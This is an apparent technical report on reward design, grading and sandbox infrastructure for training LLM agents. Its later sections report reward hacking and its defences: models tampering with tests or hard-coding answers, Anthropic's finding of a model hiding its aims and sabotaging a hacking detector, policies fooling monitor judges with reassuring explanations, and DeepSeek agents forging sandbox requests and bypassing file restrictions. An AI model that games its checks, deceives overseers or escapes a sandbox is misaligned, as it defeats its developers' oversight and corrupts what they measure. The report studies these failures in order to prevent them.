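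With sub-agents, K2.5's score rose from 72.7% to 79.0% on WideSearch, a benchmark of broad information gathering, and from 41.6% to 58.3% on Moonshot's own test. On BrowseComp it rose from 60.6% to 78.4%, but a single agent that discarded old tool results when its text grew too long reached 74.9%. Much of the improvement on BrowseComp may therefore come from keeping each agent's text short. These comparisons are between one agent and many, so they don't separate the effects of the reward terms.

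The sub-agents also let K2.5 reach a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster, with larger speedups at higher target scores. Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi website reports 80% less running time in internal tests, with up to 100 sub-agents per task. Finishing sooner doesn't necessarily mean using less computation, because each sub-agent takes its own steps. In the BrowseComp test, the coordinator could take up to 15 steps and each sub-agent up to 100.

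### Spending limits in Kimi K2.5 and K3

To control reasoning length, Moonshot alternates between two rewards when training K2.5. In one phase, a correct answer earns its reward only if it fits a token budget, though Moonshot waives the budget on problems where the model's accuracy is still low. The other phase has no such budget, because Moonshot had found that models trained only under tight budgets couldn't make good use of extra tokens later. Moonshot sets each problem's budget once, from the lengths of correct answers at the start of training, so the budget doesn't shrink as answers get shorter, as Xiaomi's reference length can. On an earlier Kimi model, this method cut output by 25% to 30% with almost no loss of accuracy.

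Moonshot's next large model, K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in general, agentic and coding domains at several levels of effort. Third-party research notes list nine specialists, one for each pairing of domain and effort level, which Moonshot combined by on-policy distillation. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) give the best account of the reward in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, where they attribute a step function to K3. A rollout within its budget earns its ordinary reward, and one that exceeds the budget earns −1 even if it succeeds.

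They compared this rule with others on Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, which completed requests in simulated apps and moved through a grid world. The budgets limited tokens, tool calls or turns. The table shows how far each rule fell short, on average, of the best rule's success rate within budget:

| What happens when a rollout exceeds its budget | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| It earns −1 | 6.0 points |
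| It earns 0 | 3.3 points |
| It stops there and then | 7.6 points |
| It loses reward for the excess, and more if overspending is common at that budget | 2.9 points |

The −1 rule generally led to the fewest budget overruns but also to fewer successes. Lamb and colleagues suspect that it makes the agent hesitant near the limit, and a short calculation supports them. Suppose an agent can either give up and earn 0, or try something that succeeds within the budget with probability $q$ and otherwise exceeds it. If exceeding the budget earns 0, trying earns $q$ on average, so the agent should always try. If exceeding it earns −1, trying earns $q-(1-q)=2q-1$ on average, so the agent should give up whenever $q$ is below one half.

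None of these penalties is potential-based either, since different rollouts end with different deductions. This is deliberate, because a user who sets a limit wants the agent to stay within it. The experiment used much smaller models than K3 and one random seed per setting, so it mainly shows the kind of trade-off the rule produces.

### Scoring office work

Before a developer can shape the reward for office tasks, the task score itself has to be reliable. Suppose a manager asks an agent to correct a supplier's price in a database and write a one-page memo about the effect on the budget. A grader in the style of *MiMo-V2.6* would use yes-or-no checks like these:

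| Check | What decides it |
|---|---|
| The database contains the new price | Program |
| The memo is one page long and in the right file format | Program |
| The memo explains the effect on the budget correctly | Language model |
| No other record or file has changed | Program |

Without the last check, an agent that overwrote every supplier's price could still pass. Xiaomi runs these tasks in local copies of files and office software that it can reset after each attempt. This lets a program compare the final state with the initial one.

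Xiaomi looks for ambiguous criteria by having the same language model judge an answer several times and by comparing different models' verdicts. Consistent judges can still apply a bad criterion, so Xiaomi also has models of different ability attempt each task. A reviewing agent then loosens criteria that reject valid work and tightens those that accept incomplete work. It also tests the checks on fake solutions that look right but fail the task. During training, Xiaomi uses a version of MiMo-V2.6 from before reinforcement learning to judge the open-ended criteria.

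A check for side effects lowers the final score, so it changes which policy is best, as it should. Like a potential, it leaves no net penalty when an agent changes a file by mistake and then restores it. A penalty on each mistaken action would remain after the repair. But because the check compares states, it catches an email sent to the wrong person only if the comparison includes the record of sent messages.

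### How penalties inflated K2-Horizon's learning curve

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The university trained five specialist copies of the largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, and merged their weights into one model. The knowledge-work specialist builds documents and spreadsheets in a sandbox, and a language model scores the files against the task's criteria. Malformed tool calls, calls to nonexistent tools and repeated calls reduce the reward.

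| Knowledge-work specialist | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 69.3% | 80.3% | +11.0 points |
| Reward after penalties | 58.9% | 80.2% | +21.3 points |
| Rollouts with an invalid call | 32.2% | 0.1% | −32.1 points |

The reward that training maximises rose by 21 points, but 10.3 of those points, or 48%, came from avoiding penalties, so the reward alone overstates the agent's improvement. The university lists penalties of 0.3 and 0.05 for this specialist. If a rollout with an invalid call lost 0.3, the average penalty at the start would have been $0.322\times0.3=0.097$, or 9.7 points, which would account for nearly all of the initial gap of 10.4.

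Nearly all of the agent's progress in learning to make valid calls came in the first 30 steps. The university kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which probably helped. When the task scores in a group are close together, a deduction of 0.3 largely determines the advantages.

The other half of the gain seems real. The share of training tasks that none of 32 attempts solved fell from 9.3% to 1.9%, and the score on the GDPval benchmark of office work rose from 45.2% to 58.7%.

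The tool-use specialist started with almost nothing to fix, and made only 81 malformed calls out of 4.74 million in its whole run. Its task reward rose from 47.3% to 53.0%, and penalties can explain hardly any of that. The search specialist's curve is misleading for a different reason. Its task reward rose from 55.4% to 61.8%, but this average leaves out rollouts that ran out of space, and their share grew from 14.3% to 22.4%. If they all count as failures, the reward went from 47.6% to 47.9%, which is practically no gain on the training tasks. (On BrowseComp, the specialist did improve from 59.2% to 62.5%.)

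The tool-call penalties also fall outside the theorem, because the agent never gets the deduction back. With a 0.3 deduction, an attempt that scores 0.8 on the task earns only 0.5, less than an unpenalised attempt that scores 0.6. For search and tool use, the university penalises only correct attempts. When the task reward is pass or fail, as in search, a penalised success earns 0.7, which is still more than any failure earns.

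### Checking selected turns: PivotRL

Instead of adjusting the reward for a whole rollout, NVIDIA and researchers at Berkeley score single turns. *PivotRL* (2026) starts from recordings of a capable model doing a task and works as follows:

1. It cuts each recording before every action and has the untrained policy propose several next actions.
2. A verifier marks each proposal acceptable or not. The method keeps only turns with mixed results and a low average, because GRPO learns nothing from a unanimous group.
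3. During training, the policy proposes new actions at the selected turns, and each acceptable action earns 1.

In two of the domains, 71% of randomly chosen turns gave no signal, so the selection avoids a lot of wasted work. The verifiers differ by domain. For terminal commands, the verifier combines the output format, similarity to the recorded command and a language model's judgment of whether the two commands are equivalent. For software repair, it compares only the name of the tool, so if the recorded agent searched the code at that point, any search by the policy earns a reward of 1.

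The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model separately on each kind of task, and compared PivotRL with plain imitation of the same recordings:

| Benchmark | Before | Imitation | PivotRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, customer service | 44.4% | 58.4% | 63.8% |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line tasks | 5.4% | 13.8% | 20.0% |
| BrowseComp, web research | 2.5% | 1.5% | 11.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairing software | 19.1% | 37.4% | 32.7% |

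PivotRL lost only on software repair, possibly because the verifier is crudest there. Both parts of the method mattered on τ²-Bench. Without selecting turns, the score was 59.7%. When the reward also required an exact match with the recorded action, the score fell to 57.3%, below the score for imitation.

PivotRL also did far less damage to other skills. On eight unrelated benchmarks, imitation lowered scores by 9.8 points on average, while PivotRL left them about the same. After training on terminal tasks, the imitating model's score on the 2025 AIME competition fell from 86.0% to 21.6%, while PivotRL's was 82.9%. The exact solution from the start of this report suggests why. If the reference model chooses an acceptable action 25% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.5, the optimal policy does so

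$$\frac{0.25\,e^{2}}{0.75+0.25\,e^{2}}=71\%$$

of the time. The acceptable actions keep their relative probabilities, and so do all the others. Imitation instead pushes the model towards one particular wording.

Generating single turns takes little compute. PivotRL reached 32.7% on SWE-Bench Verified with about 133,000 turns, while reinforcement learning on whole tasks needed 542,000 turns and took 5.5 times as long to reach the same score. But 32.7% was PivotRL's best result, so the comparison doesn't show which method would eventually score higher.

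NVIDIA used PivotRL to train Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion parameters. During the reinforcement learning stage that included PivotRL, the model's score rose from 12.9% to 61.3% on SWE-Bench Verified and from 48% to 64% on τ²-Bench. NVIDIA also trained its agents on whole tasks, so these gains didn't come from PivotRL alone.

The shaping theorem doesn't apply to PivotRL, because PivotRL's reward replaces the task reward instead of adding to it. The best policy under this reward takes the kind of step the recorded agent took, even where a shorter route exists. Every training turn also begins in a situation the recorded agent reached, so the policy gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Zhu and colleagues found that this kind of recovery is a large part of what reinforcement learning on whole tasks teaches.

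### Step scores from the trained policy itself

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Li et al., 2026) obtains a score for every step without labels, recordings or a separate reward model. It compares the probability that a policy trained with reinforcement learning assigns to an action with the probability assigned by the reference model it started from.

The derivation resembles DPO's, but it has to allow for an environment that responds unpredictably. Let $V(s)$ be the value of a state, meaning the reward that the optimal policy can expect from there on, less its KL penalty. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ there and continuing optimally. At each state, the optimal policy has the same form as the exact solution, with $Q$ in place of the reward:

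$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives the step's score, which is its advantage:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

If reinforcement learning raises the probability of checking a booking before cancelling it from 0.1 to 0.4, the log ratio is $\log 4=+1.39$. If it lowers the probability of cancelling immediately from 0.5 to 0.2, the log ratio is $\log 0.4=-0.92$.

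This score, unlike the bonuses and penalties above, does pass the theorem's test. The value of an action is its immediate reward $r(s,a)$ plus the average value of the next state $s'$, so

$$Q(s,a)-V(s)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]-V(s)$$

This is the original reward plus a shaping term with $V$ as the potential. A finished rollout has no future reward, so its potential is zero, and the shaping terms add up on average to $-V(s_0)$ for every policy. A new policy trained on these scores would therefore have the same optimum as one trained on the original reward, but it would get feedback at every step. It would also learn to exploit any flaw in that reward, since a trick the first policy learned gets a high score.

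Oh and colleagues tested the scores for judging rollouts and left training on them to others. On four agent benchmarks, each model made eight attempts at every task, and each method picked one. The average success rates were:

| How the attempt was chosen | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| Best of three general reward models | 33.6% | 54.9% |
| Step scores | 38.8% | 62.1% |
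| Always a success if there was one | 45.4% | 67.5% |

The scores also helped predict whether an attempt at τ²-Bench's airline tasks would succeed. Across four models, they ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 72% to 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the retail tasks the range was 66% to 72%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge did better for three of the four models.

These results depend on choices that the derivation doesn't settle. Oh and colleagues picked the best way of combining token scores for each task, such as averaging within each step and then taking the worst step's score, but the theorem's guarantee covers only a plain sum. Developers seldom release the true reference model, so the researchers usually substituted the pre-trained one. In a small puzzle game where they had trained the policy themselves, they could use the true reference to pick a successful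 attempt from 128 every time, while the substitute beat random choice by only 4.1 points.

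## When the policy exploits the reward: Anthropic's experiment and Xiaomi's defences

As the experiments with faulty answer checkers showed, a grader's random mistakes mostly slow learning, because the updates they cause largely cancel out. Mistakes that the policy can trigger repeatedly are more dangerous, because they can lead to reward hacking.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe reward hacking as a gap between the proxy reward, which the grader computes, and the true reward, which reflects what the developer wants. Hacking occurs when training raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls. A policy can exploit surface features (such as length), a judge's biases or its environment, or it can produce reasoning that only looks sound. Agents have the most opportunity to exploit the environment, because they can edit files and run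 commands.

### How a rare exploit becomes common

Suppose a programming task is too hard for the policy. If all eight attempts fail honestly, the policy learns nothing from them under GRPO. If one attempt tampers with the tests and passes, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the seven honest failures get −0.38 each, so the exploit is the only behaviour that training reinforces on this task. Discarding groups in which every attempt gets the same reward doesn't help, because this group contains one false success. The same exploit may also work on thousands of tasks, whereas a correct solution works only on its own.

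The exact solution of the training objective shows how far this can go. Suppose that the reference model uses an exploit in 1 of 10,000 answers, that the exploit always earns 1, and that honest answers always earn 0. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal policy uses the exploit with probability

$$\frac{0.0001\,e^{10}}{0.9999+0.0001\,e^{10}}=69\%$$

Without a KL penalty, the policy uses the exploit every time. A behaviour that occurs about once in 10,000 rollouts may never turn up in a small experiment, but a training step with 25,000 rollouts, as in MiMo-V2.6, would contain two or three examples.

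*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a task where the true reward can be measured exactly. The policy gets an arithmetic puzzle as a small program with a test file. It can solve the puzzle, or it can change the puzzle or the test. Training rewards it for passing the test and for correct formatting. A separate check, which is never used in training, shows whether it solved the original puzzle.

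Only two of the eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. How much the models cheated after this fine-tuning depended heavily on the starting model. Two Qwen models cheated in 80% to 90% of their rollouts at the peak of reinforcement learning, while the others cheated much less, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly at all.

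When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning one of the two Qwen models, it almost never cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles. Developers who train on another model's successful solutions therefore need to check how that model solved each problem, because a filter that uses the same flawed test keeps every solution that passed by cheating.

The habit also spread to other tasks. On the HumanEval programming problems, the share of apparently successful solutions that cheated rose from 3% to 38% for the same model. These solutions mostly hard-coded the expected answers, although the model had learned to cheat by altering the test. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that it had learned a general tendency to exploit rewards. (A small language model labelled the cheating, and its agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial.)

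### Anthropic's experiment

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment on whether learning to cheat on code also changes a model's behaviour unrelated to code. The researchers told a pre-trained model about several exploits, either by training it on synthetic documents that described them or by giving hints in the prompt. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because the exploits worked on them.

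The model learned to cheat, as expected. At the same point in training, its scores got sharply worse on all of the researchers' tests of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving its developers or cooperating with malicious people, although the coding tasks had not rewarded these behaviours. When training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many others, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

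In about half of its responses to simple questions, such as what its goals were, the model reasoned about hiding its real aims and appearing aligned. When the researchers asked it to help write a detector for reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Its detectors were about 65% as effective as those from a baseline model that had not learned to cheat.

Three remedies worked:

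- Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour.
- Ordinary safety training with human feedback made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved as an agent. Safety training on a wider variety of situations worked better.
- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

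Inoculation prompting provides the most informative comparison, because the runs had the same tasks, exploits and rewards, and differed only in one line of the prompt. The reward alone therefore can't explain the wider misbehaviour. A likely explanation is that the model learned in pre-training to associate cheating with bad character. Cheating against its instructions would then teach it to act like a dishonest character, which cheating with permission would not do.

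The experiment shows that this kind of generalisation is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary training. Anthropic told the model about the exploits and chose tasks on which they worked. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly because they don't have the model or the tasks.

OpenAI had seen an earlier sign of the effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a version of o3-mini that had learned to exploit its reward sabotaged oversight more often than a version that had not.

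### Follow-up experiments in 2026

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on 103 programming problems. They did five runs in each condition, including control runs with all the loopholes closed. The models that learned to cheat ended up cheating nearly 100% of the time, and their misalignment rose as they cheated more. Runs with inoculation prompts scored about the same on misalignment as runs that never learned to cheat. Misalignment stopped rising once the model always cheated, which makes sense because every answer in a group then earned the same reward, so GRPO had no learning signal.

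They then tried to inoculate the model by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to approve of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning, but learning to hack made it more misaligned than models without this preparation, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A model's stated opinion of cheating is therefore a poor guide to how cheating will affect it. The researchers used only one model and one environment, and had altered the tests to be wrong, so the model had little chance of passing honestly.

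Other models have responded differently. OLMo 3 models learned to cheat reliably, but became misaligned only in some runs and on some tests. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B learned many exploits without hints and cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks, but their behaviour on broader tests hardly changed. They may have learned specific tricks instead of a general trait. Results for inoculation prompting are also mixed. Jose and Stastny cite an earlier replication that found no measurable benefit.

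Remedies that seem to work may still leave some misalignment that ordinary tests miss. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat. The model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 25% when the prompt asked for a code-like format. Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations also left misalignment that such cues could bring out.

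With inoculation prompting, the cue can be the inoculation prompt, a harmless prompt with a similar form, or even one with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the model learned from its own outputs or from examples with reasoning. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own outputs, so the problem may be smaller there. But Dubiński and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, and Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in its production training.

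### Xiaomi's defences

Preventing the cheating avoids these uncertainties. In Xiaomi's early experiments, the policy often found a published fix for a bug instead of working out its own. Such a patch passes the tests, so the reward is 1 even though the policy hasn't solved the problem. *MiMo-V2.6* describes five defences:

1. Before reinforcement learning, Xiaomi turns cases of cheating into corrective examples. The model reviews its faulty reasoning, rewrites that step and continues from the task description. Xiaomi says that this improved alignment but gives no figures.
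2. It removes leaked solutions from the environments, including leftovers from building the software and later versions of the code. It also blocks network access to published fixes and tells the policy not to look for them.
3. A separate agent tries to cheat in the cleaned environments. It starts from known methods and looks for new ones. Xiaomi closes the gaps it finds and runs it again, and repeated this until the agent could no longer cheat in any environment.
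4. Xiaomi regularly audits rollouts during training, because the policy may discover something the agent missed.
5. If the group grader confirms that a programming rollout relied on an external or leaked answer, its reward becomes 0 before the trainer computes any advantages.

The search agent found many exploits that Xiaomi had not seen in training, and it kept finding new ones after each round of fixes. But a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that an environment is secure. If the agent finds a certain exploit in 5% of its searches, it has a 36% chance of missing that exploit in 20 searches in a row ($0.95^{20}$), and the policy makes far more than 20 attempts.

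Setting the reward to zero has an advantage over a smaller penalty. Khalifa and colleagues deducted between 0.25 and 0.75 from the reward for detected cheating, which brought cheating below 20% and let the true success rate recover. The table shows the advantage that GRPO would give to a cheating rollout in two groups of eight, ignoring the reward for formatting:

| Group | No penalty | Deduction of 0.75 | Reward of 0 |
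|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cheats, 7 fail | +2.65 | +2.65 | 0 |
| 2 solve the task, 2 cheat, 4 fail | +1.00 | −0.15 | −0.58 |

In the first group, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the deduction. Xiaomi leaves out that division, so the cheating rollout's advantage would be smaller but still positive. A partial deduction therefore works only if the policy sometimes solves the task honestly. On any task, a reward of 0 makes cheating no better than failing, if the grader catches the cheating.

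Punishing a model for reasoning openly about cheating is riskier. OpenAI found that this can teach the model to hide its intentions while still cheating at a high rate, as Khalifa and colleagues recount.

### Why the detected rate is not the true rate

Throughout the full training runs of both MiMo-V2.6 models, Xiaomi's confirmed cases stayed below 2% of rollouts. To see how this relates to the true rate, let $h$ be the share of rollouts that cheat, $s$ the probability that the grader catches a cheating rollout, and $f$ the probability that it wrongly flags an honest one. The detected rate is then

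$$d=s\,h+f\,(1-h)$$

If the grader never flags an honest rollout and catches half of the cheating ones, a detected rate of 2% means a true rate of 4%. If it catches only a tenth, the true rate is 20%. Xiaomi doesn't report how many cases its grader misses. The grader also looks only for external or leaked answers, so it wouldn't count a patch that passes just because the tests are weak.

Training can make the detected rate less informative. Suppose the policy uses each of two exploits in 1% of rollouts, and the grader catches 90% of one and 10% of the other. The true rate is 2% and the detected rate is 1%. Because caught rollouts earn nothing, training may eliminate the easily detected exploit while the other grows to 10% of rollouts. The true rate is now 10%, but the detected rate is still 1%.

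*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports a shift of this kind. Language models judging code were more likely to miss an exploit if the policy added a reassuring explanation. When such a judge monitored training, 29% of exploits were followed by an explanation, compared with 5% without a judge. More accurate judges led to less hacking, but real judges gave worse results than simulated judges of the same accuracy, probably because real judges' errors follow patterns that a policy can learn.

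Long rollouts are especially hard to judge. In *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, the four strongest judges were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two sources with long tool-use records than on the other open-ended sources. MiMo-V2.6's rollouts averaged more than 100,000 tokens.

Comparing rollouts, as Xiaomi's grader does, should help. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which showing a detector ten rollouts together raised its score from 0.45 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect. But for exploits visible only in the meaning of the code, the score stayed between 0 and 0.4. Detectors trained on examples from early experiments may also miss later exploits. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) cites research in which detectors trained on cheating that researchers had prompted often missed cheating that arose during reinforcement learning.

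Xiaomi's grader also started from the same family of models as the policy, so the two may share blind spots. A policy can learn to take the grader into account. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task was graded or supervised as reinforcement learning went on. This may not lead to cheating, but if a model behaves well when it can tell it is being tested, that is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere.

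The best way to estimate the true rate of cheating is to compare the reward with a better check that isn't used in training, as in the arithmetic puzzles. For real software, experts could examine a random sample of rollouts, including ones the grader has cleared. At a true rate of 10%, a sample of 200 would contain about 20 cheating rollouts, enough to show that a detected rate of 1% is far too low.

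### Are rule-based checks safer?

DeepSeek chose rule-based checks for R1-Zero partly because policies had exploited its reward models. The evidence supports that choice for mathematics with known answers, where such checks rarely accept a wrong answer. Language models acting as judges are much easier to fool. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3-70B accepted a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, with no solution, 81% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 15% of the time.

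In one cited training comparison, a rule-based checker only limited the policy's final accuracy, but with a generative judge, the reward eventually continued to rise while true performance fell. The policy did not exploit a trained verifier that produced a verdict without written reasoning, so some trained graders are more vulnerable to exploitation than others.

The cases in this section are evidence that rules are not always safe. Anthropic's model, the models in the arithmetic puzzles and Xiaomi's early policies all exploited tasks graded by running tests. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which an automated attacker found incorrect patches that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. An exact rule offers little protection if it checks too little, or if the policy can alter the test or find the answer.

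The check's exposure to the policy therefore matters at least as much as whether it uses a trained model. When a program outside the policy's reach compares a final number with a stored answer, the policy can only solve the problem or guess. An agent that works for hours in the same environment as its tests has many more ways to pass them. Developers can reduce these options without replacing the rules. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, better protection of the graders for agent tasks cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without changing the task success rate.

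Xiaomi combines tests with a language model, so a policy can earn a reward by cheating only if it gets past both. This limits the damage from errors in either one.

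## Running graders at scale: DeepSeek, Xiaomi and AgentOmnia

Combining tests with a language model makes a reward harder to cheat but more expensive to compute. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, reinforcement learning with about 25,000 rollouts per step cost Xiaomi $2.6 million for Pro, the larger model, and $0.9 million for Flash. Generating the rollouts accounted for 43.8% of Pro's cost, updating the weights for 43.5%, and grading for 12.7%, or about $0.33 million.

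Grading cost about 44 cents per rollout, averaged over the run's roughly 750,000 rollouts. That is about a thousand times what Gemma 4 26B cost per answer in the rubric experiments, because Xiaomi's group grader is an agent that reads long records and runs its own tests. Grading was still by far the smallest of the three costs, and doubling it would have raised the run's total cost by only 13%.

### The path of one rollout

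Agents do their work in sandboxes, isolated environments with their own files and processes. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandman*, describe a service that created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs at Amazon in two weeks of October 2026. A software-repair rollout goes through these stages:

1. The trainer requests a sandbox that contains the code, and waits until it is ready.
2. The policy writes a command, the sandbox runs it, and the policy reads the result and continues. The sandbox spends 74% to 91% of its life waiting for the policy's next action.
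3. The trainer extracts the policy's changes as a patch. It leaves out test-configuration files, because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests.
4. The trainer requests a second sandbox, applies the patch there and runs the tests. The rollout waits first for the sandbox and then for the test results.
5. The finished rollout waits for the others in its group, because GRPO needs all their rewards to compute the advantages.
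6. The learner, the part of the system that updates the weights, trains on the completed groups.

Xiaomi's group grader comes between the last two stages, since it compares all the attempts.

In three of Amazon's four sets of runs, the learner spent 65% to 78% of its time waiting for rollouts. Yan and colleagues broke down each wait by what had delayed the rollout that ended it. Getting the first sandbox took at most 0.9% of the learner's time, and getting a new grading sandbox took 4.5% to 6.8%. Running the tests took 8% to 11%, or 38% when Amazon ran two test suites. The policy's own work presumably accounts for most of the remaining waiting time.

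Shortening one of these waits doesn't necessarily speed up training. Keeping grading sandboxes ready cut the typical wait for one from 6.2 seconds to 0.12, but Amazon had to reserve 2.46 times as much processor time. In three pairs of runs, training wasn't clearly faster after the first step. Training is asynchronous, so the learner updates the weights with whatever groups are complete while other rollouts continue, and a short delay to one rollout often doesn't delay anything else.

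### DeepSeek's sandbox platform

DeepSeek needs far more sandboxes at once. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions hundreds of thousands running simultaneously on a platform called DSec. According to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), one unit of the platform, with about 160 machines and 30,000 processor cores, creates about 3 million sandboxes a day and has run about 380,000 at once. By September 2026, training needed millions at a time, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

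At its peak, the unit had almost 13 sandboxes per core. This works because about 90% of them use at most 5% of the processing power they request. Amazon found similarly low use but reserves the full amount each sandbox requests. It estimates that its sandboxes cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs, the processors that run and train the model.

DSec offers four kinds of environment because more strongly isolated ones use more memory and start more slowly. Short programs run in containers that have already been started. Most software tasks get their own container, security tasks get a small virtual machine, and tasks that need a complete operating system, such as Android, get a full virtual machine.

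The sandbox also has to protect the grader from the policy. DeepSeek's agents searched the platform's logs for leftover answers and tried to forge requests to the program that runs commands inside the sandbox. After DeepSeek restricted access to these files, one agent tried to bypass the restriction by swapping the contents of two files at a low level, which corrupted the file system and shut it down. Amazon found that in an earlier version of its service, an unrelated program on the same cluster could run commands inside a sandbox, which could have changed the reward in a grading sandbox.

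### Why restarting a rollout favours short answers

DeepSeek's GPUs are shared, and a more urgent job can take them at any moment. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, discarding the unfinished answers and generating new ones later is mathematically incorrect, because short answers are more likely to finish before an interruption.

Suppose that the policy writes answers of 1,000 and 10,000 tokens equally often, and that each token carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of interruption. A short answer finishes with probability $0.9999^{1000}=0.905$, and a long one with probability $0.9999^{10000}=0.368$. If the system starts afresh after every interruption, the share of short answers among the finished ones is

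$$\frac{0.5\times0.905}{0.5\times0.905+0.5\times0.368}=71\%$$

although the policy writes them only half the time. More generally, if $h$ is the chance of interruption per token and $|y|$ is the length of answer $y$, the finished answers follow the distribution

$$P(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi(y\mid x)\,(1-h)^{|y|}\;\approx\;\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-h|y|}$$

This has the same form as the exact solution of the training objective, with a penalty of $\beta h$ per token. The learner therefore trains on answers from a policy that already seems trained to be brief, although the reward has no length term.

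GRPO's baseline only partly corrects for this. If half the answers of each length are right, the average advantage is zero for both lengths, so the first update doesn't favour either. But the batch contains about 2.5 times as many correct short answers as correct long ones, so the update reinforces the correct short answers that much more strongly. The policy gets better at short answers sooner, and later updates shift it towards them.

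To avoid this bias, DeepSeek saves each token as soon as the policy writes it. After an interruption, the policy continues from the last saved token, so every answer eventually finishes and the proportions stay half and half. Regenerating the same answer with the same random numbers would also remove the bias, if the software reproduced its results exactly. But the system would have to repeat the lost work, so in this example it would generate about 17,000 tokens on average to finish a 10,000-token answer.

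An agent's sandbox needs the same care, because running a command twice can do damage, such as adding the same line to a file again. DSec originally recorded the result of every command and replayed the records when training resumed. For V4.1, DeepSeek moved the program that runs the agent off the shared GPUs, so both the program and its sandbox survive an interruption. DSec can also pause an interrupted job's sandboxes to free their memory.

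### Short rollouts also finish first

Asynchronous training has a similar bias at the start of a run, even without interruptions. Short rollouts finish first, so they dominate the first batches. Later, long rollouts that began earlier finish alongside new short ones, and the mixture evens out. DeepSeek can discard some of the early short rollouts and limit how many run at once from each dataset.

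The timing of new rollouts also matters. DeepSeek first started them a whole batch at a time, which made training oscillate. It then started a new prompt each time a group finished, but this stalled when one rollout in a group was slow, which is common in large groups. At least 1% of DSec's sandboxes last more than three hours, and if long rollouts occur independently, about 15% of groups of 16 contain at least one ($1-0.99^{16}$). DeepSeek now starts a new group whenever enough rollouts have finished, whichever groups they belong to.

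In Xiaomi's training, average task running times varied 66-fold across 25 data sources. To keep the intended mixture, Xiaomi runs more rollouts at once from slow sources and from sources that often produce groups with identical rewards, which it discards. Suppose two sources should contribute the same number of groups per step. Rollouts from the first take 10 minutes and none of its groups are discarded, while rollouts from the second take two hours and half of its groups are discarded. The second source then needs $12\times2=24$ times as many rollouts running at once. After a restart, Xiaomi fills the gaps in the first batch with stored rollouts from slow sources.

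Waiting also makes rollouts out of date. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes replacing the policy's weights partway through a rollout, which can then contain tokens from several versions of the policy. DeepSeek drops tokens from the update if the version that generated them is too old. This may bring back some of the bias against long rollouts, since their first tokens are the oldest.

### Sending each rollout to the right grader

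A training run with many kinds of task needs many graders. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super with 21 graders on 37 datasets, for a total of about 1.2 million rollouts. *Multi-Environment RLVR (Stages 1.1–1.3)* lists three language models among the judges: one with 235 billion parameters for comparing answers and checking instructions, one with 4 billion for safety, and a generative reward model for comparing pairs of responses. NVIDIA ran them on the same cluster of 109 machines as the training.

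*AgentOmnia* (2026), a July report from Huawei Cloud on training a 30-billion-parameter agent, explains how such a system can choose between graders. A router uses each task's label to select rules, a rubric with a language model as the judge, or both. Either kind of grader returns 0 or 1. If a rule-based check crashes, the router sends the rollout to a judge instead, so that it still gets a reward.

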